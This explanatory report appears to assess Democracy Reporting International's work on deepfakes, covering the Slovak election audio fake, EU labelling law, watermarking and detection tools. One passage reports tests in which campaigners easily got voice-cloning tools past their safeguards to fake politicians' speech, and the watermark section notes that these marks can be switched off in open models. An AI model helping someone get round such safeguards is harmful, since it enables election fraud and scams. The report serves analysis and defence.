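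The manager also received emails that seemed to come from the director and from a lawyer handling the purchase, including a letter authorising the lawyer to act. The cloned voice made these messages more believable, but we cannot tell whether the fraud would have failed without it. The claim that the criminals used voice cloning comes from the Emirati investigation, which the American filing summarises.

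### The fake recording before Slovakia's election

Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election on 30 September 2023, a recording spread in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the pro-European party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to talk to Monika Tódová, a well-known journalist, about rigging the vote. According to the International Press Institute, he appeared to describe buying votes in Roma villages. Allen pointed out that another fake had appeared a day earlier, in which Šimečka seemed to promise to raise beer prices.

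*Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax* (Kőváry Sólymos, 2023) traced how the second recording spread. Štefan Harabin, a pro-Kremlin former justice minister, shared it on Telegram at 12:05 on 28 September. He had forwarded it from a private account, where the trail ended. At about 3 p.m. that day, the former member of parliament Peter Marček posted it on Facebook, where his posts got around 50,000 views. The total eventually passed 100,000. The clip was a still picture with subtitles and poor sound.

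The police warned about AI fakes within an hour of Marček's post. AFP began checking the recording at 3:45 p.m. and published its findings shortly before 10 p.m. Its fact-checker, Robert Barca, had no reliable and affordable tool for detecting AI audio. He consulted experts and pointed to passages with unnatural intonation. Facebook labelled the post as false that day, but it stayed on Marček's profile.

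Slovakia's pre-election silence, a ban on campaigning in the last 48 hours, made a public response harder. According to The Dial's *How to Deepfake an Election*, it kept the media and the government from making specific statements about the recording. The police warning did not even name Šimečka. He and Tódová's newspaper still immediately denied that the recording was real, and AFP published its check. Schneier's *Deepfake Election Interference in Slovakia* also quotes a report that the manipulated media policy of Meta, which owns Facebook, covered faked video but not audio.

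Robert Fico's party Smer, which opposed military aid to Ukraine, won the election with about 23% of the vote to Progressive Slovakia's 18%, although exit polls had put Smer behind. Some commentators concluded that a deepfake had swung an election for the first time. *The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation* supports a version of this view. It argues that the recording was key to mobilising disenchanted voters, but calls its own analysis speculative because the data are limited.

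De Nadal and Jančárik (2024), in *Beyond the deepfake hype*, consider that explanation too simple. Fico's supporters were less willing to talk to pollsters, so the exit polls probably understated his support. Exit polls also ask people how they have just voted, so they should have picked up much of any change the recording had caused two days earlier. The gap between the polls and the result is therefore poor evidence that the recording influenced the vote. De Nadal and Jančárik also point to years of pro-Russian propaganda, historical ties to Russia and very low trust in public institutions. Only 18% of Slovaks trusted their government before the election, and more than half believed false stories about election manipulation.

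Tomáš Valášek, the vice-president of Progressive Slovakia, also doubted that the fake had worked. In a news report reprinted by the AI Incident Database, he said the party's own analysis suggested that the party had done better among undecided voters in the final days. His doubt is notable because a losing party has a reason to blame a fake, but the party's analysis does not settle the question.

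Nobody has shown that the recording changed the result, though it may have changed some votes. De Nadal and Jančárik themselves criticise researchers who play down deepfakes on the grounds that few people read online misinformation. These researchers may miss what circulates in private messages, and in Slovakia prominent politicians spread the recording to their own followers.

The case fits Heikal's warning about public figures better than the fear of mass production. Both victims had often spoken in public, so a forger had plenty of material. But one crude recording drew international attention because it came at the right moment, repeated a fear of fraud that many voters already had and reached them through politicians they knew. Its origin remains unknown. On the day the recording appeared, Russia's foreign intelligence service accused the United States of manipulating the election, but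 Slovak officials could not prove a connection.

### Cloned voices since 2023

Voice-cloning tools have continued to offer little protection against political misuse. In May 2024, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024), a campaign group, tried to make six popular tools produce false statements in the voices of eight politicians, including Joe Biden, Donald Trump and Emmanuel Macron. It succeeded in 193 of 240 attempts, or 80%. One tool also wrote whole speeches full of disinformation. The following year, the American consumer group Consumer Reports examined six leading tools and found that users could easily get round the safeguards on five of them, according to Biometric Update's *'Hi mom, it's me'*. Both tests measured how easily someone could make a fake, not how many people do so or with what effect.

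By the 2026 American midterm elections, criminals were combining the second and third of Heikal's risks. *Scammers clone candidates' voices to steal cash and voter data* (Markovic, 2026) reported an FBI warning about fraudsters who imitated candidates. Their schemes included fake political fundraising groups, supposed campaign investments and false voter registration pages. The fraudsters use a politician's voice to win victims' trust and obtain their money or personal data, whatever happens in the election.

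Walker (2026), in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, reported that experts also worried about voters doubting real material as AI-generated campaign advertisements spread. At the time of the Slovak case, Michael Colborne of the investigative group Bellingcat had already told Kőváry Sólymos that people were dismissing material as AI without any proof.

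## What did it advise, and what has come of the advice?

DRI set out its main advice in ten recommendations at the end of its September 2022 report on text-to-image models. By December 2026 the EU had turned part of this advice into law, most importantly by requiring AI companies to mark what their systems generate. Nobody had acted on other parts, such as binding checks by the websites that host AI models. In October 2023 DRI also published a guide to detecting AI-generated media, but many of its clues no longer work.

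### The recommendations

The table lists the ten recommendations that Böswald and Almeida Saab based on their threat assessment and shows how far each had been carried out by December 2026.

| No. | Advice | Mainly addressed to | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A binding code of conduct and an open standard for authenticating content | Lawmakers, AI companies | Partly met |
| 2 | Binding checks by code-hosting sites | GitHub, Hugging Face | Not met |
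| 3 | Filtered training data, to reduce bias | AI companies | Left to each company |
| 4 | Constant evaluation of models, with audits and documentation of the data | AI companies | Partly met |
| 5 | Minimum standards written jointly | Regulators, AI companies | Partly met |
| 6 | Stricter rules for combinations of synthetic media | Platforms | Not required by law |
| 7 | More data on how platforms enforce their rules | Platforms | Partly met |
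| 8 | Media literacy programmes that use games | No one in particular | No general duty |
| 9 | Warning people in advance instead of correcting falsehoods afterwards | Civil society, media | Partly met |
| 10 | A forum for exchange | Researchers, civil society, platforms | Partly met, by DRI's own meetings |

The second recommendation was the least practical. Böswald and Almeida Saab wanted code-hosting sites to check that content was authentic before distributing it, but these sites distribute models, which users later run on their own computers to make pictures. A site could check whether a model adds a watermark, but the report does not propose that.

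DRI made further recommendations in its later briefs. Heikal asked AI companies to obtain a person's consent before a user could clone that person's voice, security firms to develop detectors for AI audio, and governments to warn the public about calls from familiar-sounding voices. After their test of open models, Giannaccini and Kleineidam asked developers to test LLMs in closed environments before release and have people try to make the models misbehave. They wanted hosting sites to encourage safeguards, a milder request than the binding checks of 2022, and suggested that developers could sign a statement that their models were safe. They also thought "some regulation" would be appropriate for foundation models, the large models on which other products run.

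### How provenance technology works and fails

The first recommendation depends on provenance technology. Its simplest form is a visible mark, such as the coloured squares in the corner of a DALL-E 2 picture. Anyone can crop it out, and the forensic experts DRI interviewed considered it closer to branding than protection.

An invisible watermark is part of the picture itself. *Synthetic Media Exposed* (Beyer, Almeida Saab and Böswald, 2023) gives the example of software that slightly adjusts the colour value of every tenth pixel. Suppose it makes all these values even. In an ordinary photograph about half would be even by chance, so the probability that 100 of them are all even is roughly $(1/2)^{100}$, or practically zero. A program that checks for this pattern can therefore recognise the picture. Resizing would destroy such a simple pattern because it blends neighbouring pixels. Developers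 can build tougher watermarks, but someone running an open model may be able to switch off the step that adds them.

Watermarks for text work by influencing the choice of words. Before the model picks each word, the software randomly labels part of the vocabulary "green" and slightly favours those words. If half the vocabulary is green each time, a detector can test a text of $T$ words, of which $G$ are green, with the formula

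$$z = \frac{G - T/2}{\sqrt{T/4}}$$

The result is the number of standard deviations by which the count of green words exceeds the number expected by chance. If 65% of the words are green, an 800-word article scores 8.5, which would almost never happen by chance. A 20-word post with the same share scores only 1.3, and about 13% of unmarked posts of that length would contain at least as many green words. For this reason, Beyer and colleagues advise against using the method for tweets. Giannaccini and Kleineidam later recommended watermarking LLM output so that social media sites could recognise AI-generated misinformation, though much of it consists of short posts.

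Signed metadata is a record of a file's origin with a cryptographic signature. If anyone alters the record or the picture, the signature no longer matches. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, whose members include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC, develops an open standard for it. But most social media platforms delete metadata when users upload a file, and screenshots do not preserve it, so a missing signature does not prove that a picture is fake. A valid signature shows who signed the file, but not whether its caption is true.

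The last method is a database of image fingerprints. The AI company uses a hash function to turn each picture its system makes into a short code, and stores the codes. Anyone can then compute the code of a suspect picture and look it up. Even the smallest change to a file produces a different code, so a copy that a platform has compressed will not match. Beyer and colleagues present this sensitivity as protection against tampering. It helps prove that an original is intact, but it makes copies of a fake harder to recognise. DRI's experts also worried that the database would become too large if a model produced very many images, as DALL-E 2 soon did.

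### What EU law now requires

All these methods need the cooperation of whoever runs the image generator, so DRI wanted a binding rule. Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, now provides one. Companies must put machine-readable marks on the audio, images, video and text their systems generate. Those who use AI professionally must disclose deepfakes. They must also disclose AI-generated text on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

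These duties began on 2 August 2026. The EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave companies with systems already on the market until 2 December to start marking their output, so that they could adapt without disrupting the market. Nobody has to mark content already in circulation before 2 August, according to the law firm Cobalt. Companies that fail to mark their output as required risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026). It is too early to know how many comply.

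The details are in a code of practice, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published on 10 June 2026. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) describes the code as voluntary, and under the new regulation a company that follows it is not legally presumed to comply with the Act. DRI had wanted a binding code and a single open standard, so the EU has only partly met its first recommendation.

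The law goes against DRI's advice on one point. Böswald and Almeida Saab asked platforms not to flag synthetic content by default, because much of it is harmless. Article 50 requires the maker of a deepfake to disclose it even if it is harmless, although the rule is lighter for art and satire. A rule that doesn't depend on harm is simpler to apply, but a propagandist who works anonymously from outside the EU is unlikely to obey it.

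There is no evidence that DRI influenced these rules. The labelling duty was already in the Commission's draft of April 2021, before DRI's report, and the draft defined deepfakes broadly enough to include realistic pictures made from a written description. Böswald and Almeida Saab wrote in 2022, though, that the proposed laws did not mention text-to-image generation and would leave most uses of AI largely unregulated.

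The EU has met DRI's request for some regulation of foundation models. Its rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and Massa, Grech and Scicluna note that enforcement powers followed a year later. Developers must document their models, with exceptions for many open ones, and must evaluate the most powerful models for serious risks. The small open models that DRI tested, which prompted its recommendation, are far below the threshold for those evaluations.

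The advice on joint minimum standards included "sandboxes", in which companies try out systems under a regulator's supervision. National authorities now have until 2 August 2027 to set these up, according to the compliance company Usercentrics. The EU has also postponed the rules for high-risk AI to 2 December 2027, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains. Those rules cover systems intended to influence elections, which the Act lists as high-risk.

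Heikal's proposal to require consent has become law only for sexual material. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that make realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The ban also applies to general systems that can foreseeably produce such material and lack reasonable safeguards. It does not cover cloning a politician's voice for a fake speech. The regulation mentions cleaning training data as a possible safeguard. DRI's third recommendation was similar, but its aim was to reduce bias.

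The main law for platforms is the Digital Services Act (DSA). The largest platforms must make a yearly assessment of the risks their services create, including risks to elections, take measures against those risks and undergo an independent audit. The law suggests prominent labels on deepfakes as one such measure, but it has no specific rule for combinations such as a false article with a generated picture. While the DSA was still a draft, campaign groups complained that its provisions on risk were too vague for platforms to know what to do.

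The DSA also lets approved researchers request internal data from the largest platforms to study these risks. This partly meets the seventh recommendation, although DRI wanted the platforms to be more open themselves. In practice, researchers have struggled to get access. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

Media literacy has received less legal support. The AI Act's literacy duty covers the staff of organisations that provide or use AI, not the public, and the 2026 regulation weakened it. These organisations must take measures to support their staff's learning about AI, but they no longer have to ensure that staff know enough about it.

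### Does debunking fail?

The ninth recommendation was that civil society and the media shift from debunking, which corrects a falsehood after it has spread, to prebunking, which prepares people for it beforehand. Böswald and Almeida Saab argued that corrections "are ineffective for people who already believe false content". They cited no evidence, and experiments suggest that the claim is too strong.

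Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood tested 22 fact-checks in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom for *The global effectiveness of fact-checking* (2021). The corrections reduced false beliefs by about 0.6 points on a five-point scale, and most of the effects were still measurable more than two weeks later. These are averages for all participants, including people who had never believed the claims.

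In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked more than 2,000 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and discuss it with an LLM, which answered their particular arguments. Their belief in it fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. A personal conversation is much more intensive than a fact-checking article, but the experiment shows that evidence can change believers' minds.

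DRI's claim is partly true. Corrections can't help people who never see them. In *Fact-checking* (2020), Nathan Walter and colleagues combined the results of earlier experiments and found that corrections worked on average, but people's existing beliefs weakened the effect considerably.

Prebunking has measurable but modest effects. In *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (2022), Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues showed YouTube users short videos about manipulation techniques, such as emotional language and false choices. Within a day, viewers were about 5% better than a control group at recognising these techniques. The result does not show whether they later believed or shared fewer falsehoods.

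In *Timing matters when correcting fake news* (2021), Nadia Brashier and colleagues showed participants "true" or "false" tags before, while or after they read headlines. Tags shown afterwards reduced errors a week later by about a quarter, and tags shown beforehand by less than a tenth. A tag shown beforehand warns about only one headline, while a lesson in manipulation techniques may help against falsehoods nobody has checked yet. The evidence supports adding prebunking to fact-checking, but not replacing one with the other.

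### The detection guide

Beyer, Almeida Saab and Böswald wrote *Synthetic Media Exposed* for civil society groups, researchers and policymakers. They interviewed five experts and consulted representatives of ISD, the Global Public Policy Institute and other groups while writing it. DRI presented the guide on 10 October 2023 in a webinar, where Aiganysh Aidarbekova of Bellingcat reviewed it.

The guide's first half explains checks that need little or no special technology. For images it lists seven things to look for:

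- visible watermarks
- people who look too perfect
- body parts that do not connect properly
- odd proportions, especially of hands, teeth and ears
- shadows that do not fit the light
- garbled writing
- objects that merge or repeat

The fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon, which briefly moved the US stock market in May 2023, shows how the last check works. A reader who enlarges the picture and follows the edges where objects meet will find that the fence seems to melt into the barriers. The reader then compares the building with photographs of the real Pentagon and sees that they don't match. The second finding is stronger, because compression can blur the edges in a genuine photograph but cannot change the architecture. The guide also recommends a reverse image search, which can help find where the picture first appeared.

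For video, the guide suggests checking lighting, eye and body movements, reflections, and whether the lips match the words. Its example for reflections is poor, because the video is a real speech by Kamala Harris with a false soundtrack, and the guide mentions only the blurred background and low picture quality. For audio, it lists robotic tone, mispronunciation, unnatural pauses, wrong rhythm, and a voice that doesn't quite match the speaker's. In one recording, an imitation of Barack Obama's voice reads a German poem by Rilke and produces gibberish. For text, the guide recommends looking for outdated facts, repetition, and leftover error messages such as "as an AI model".

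Metadata can provide further clues. In 2022 the research group EU DisinfoLab examined videos from Doppelganger, a Russian campaign that copied the websites of at least 17 media outlets. It found that the videos' makers had used computers with Russian language settings, and that one computer's clock was set to a time zone that includes part of Siberia. The guide includes short programs for reading metadata from many files, but warns that forgers can change or remove it.

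The second half covers newer methods. Some image detectors check the frequencies that make up a picture for regular grids, which are rarer in photographs. Intel's FakeCatcher looks for the tiny changes in skin colour that a heartbeat causes. Some text detectors measure how predictable each word is, because LLMs tend to choose likely words. Audio detectors can estimate the shape of the speaker's vocal tract from the sound and flag a shape that no human could have.

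DRI tried several detection tools, and the results were less encouraging than its guide suggests. One detector gave a crude Stable Diffusion picture of Joe Biden's arrest a 54% probability of being artificial. DRI counts this as correct, but it is barely better than chance. A detector from the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs recognised the company's own audio with 98% confidence but missed a clip made with another company's software. OpenAI withdrew its text detector because of low accuracy while DRI was still writing the guide.

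### What still works

Beyer and colleagues warned that the visible errors might disappear, and many soon did. By 2025 the leading image generators could draw hands correctly and some could write flawless text, according to the Global Investigative Journalism Network's *AI Detection Reporting Guide*. Misaligned ears and painted-on teeth had become rare. The old clues can now mislead people. The guide describes an experienced fact-checker who declared an AI image authentic because the hand had five fingers. Outdated facts are also a poor sign of AI-written text now that chatbots can search the web.

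GIJN still recommends checking whether people look too polished for the situation, though retouched photographs can also fail that test. It also suggests checking whether parallel lines on a building meet at one vanishing point and whether shadows from the sun are consistent. GIJN illustrates these errors with DALL-E 2, a 2022 model, so the example is weak evidence of how often newer models make them.

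Checking content against outside facts will remain useful for longer because it does not depend on flaws in the software. A video that supposedly showed a summer Israeli strike on Iran's Evin Prison contained leafless shrubs, and turned out to be based on a 2023 photograph. A journalist can also check whether a politician could have been at the place shown, or call someone back on an official number.

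Automatic detectors work best on clear files close to the original. *TRIED* (2025), by anlen and Wojciak of WITNESS, draws on cases that the organisation's network of forensic experts examined. The tools failed on a poor-quality video that supposedly showed the Philippine president taking cocaine. Loud music hampered analysis of a recording attributed to Georgia's president, and overlapping voices hampered analysis of an alleged phone call with an Indian politician. Gaps in training data for local languages and accents cause further errors, so the tools are often weakest in countries with few other resources for checking.

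Laboratory scores can therefore be misleading. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025), Nuria Chandra and colleagues collected deepfakes that had circulated online in 2024. Leading open-source detectors scored 45% to 50% lower on them than in earlier tests. Commercial tools did better but did not match human forensic analysts.

Even an accurate detector produces many false alarms when fakes are rare. Intel's team reported 96% accuracy for FakeCatcher, a figure DRI could not verify. If the tool were right 96% of the time for both real and fake videos, and 1 in 100 videos were fake, then among 10,000 videos it would catch 96 of the 100 fakes but also flag 396 real ones. About four out of five alarms would be wrong, so a journalist who treated each alarm as proof would mostly discredit genuine footage.
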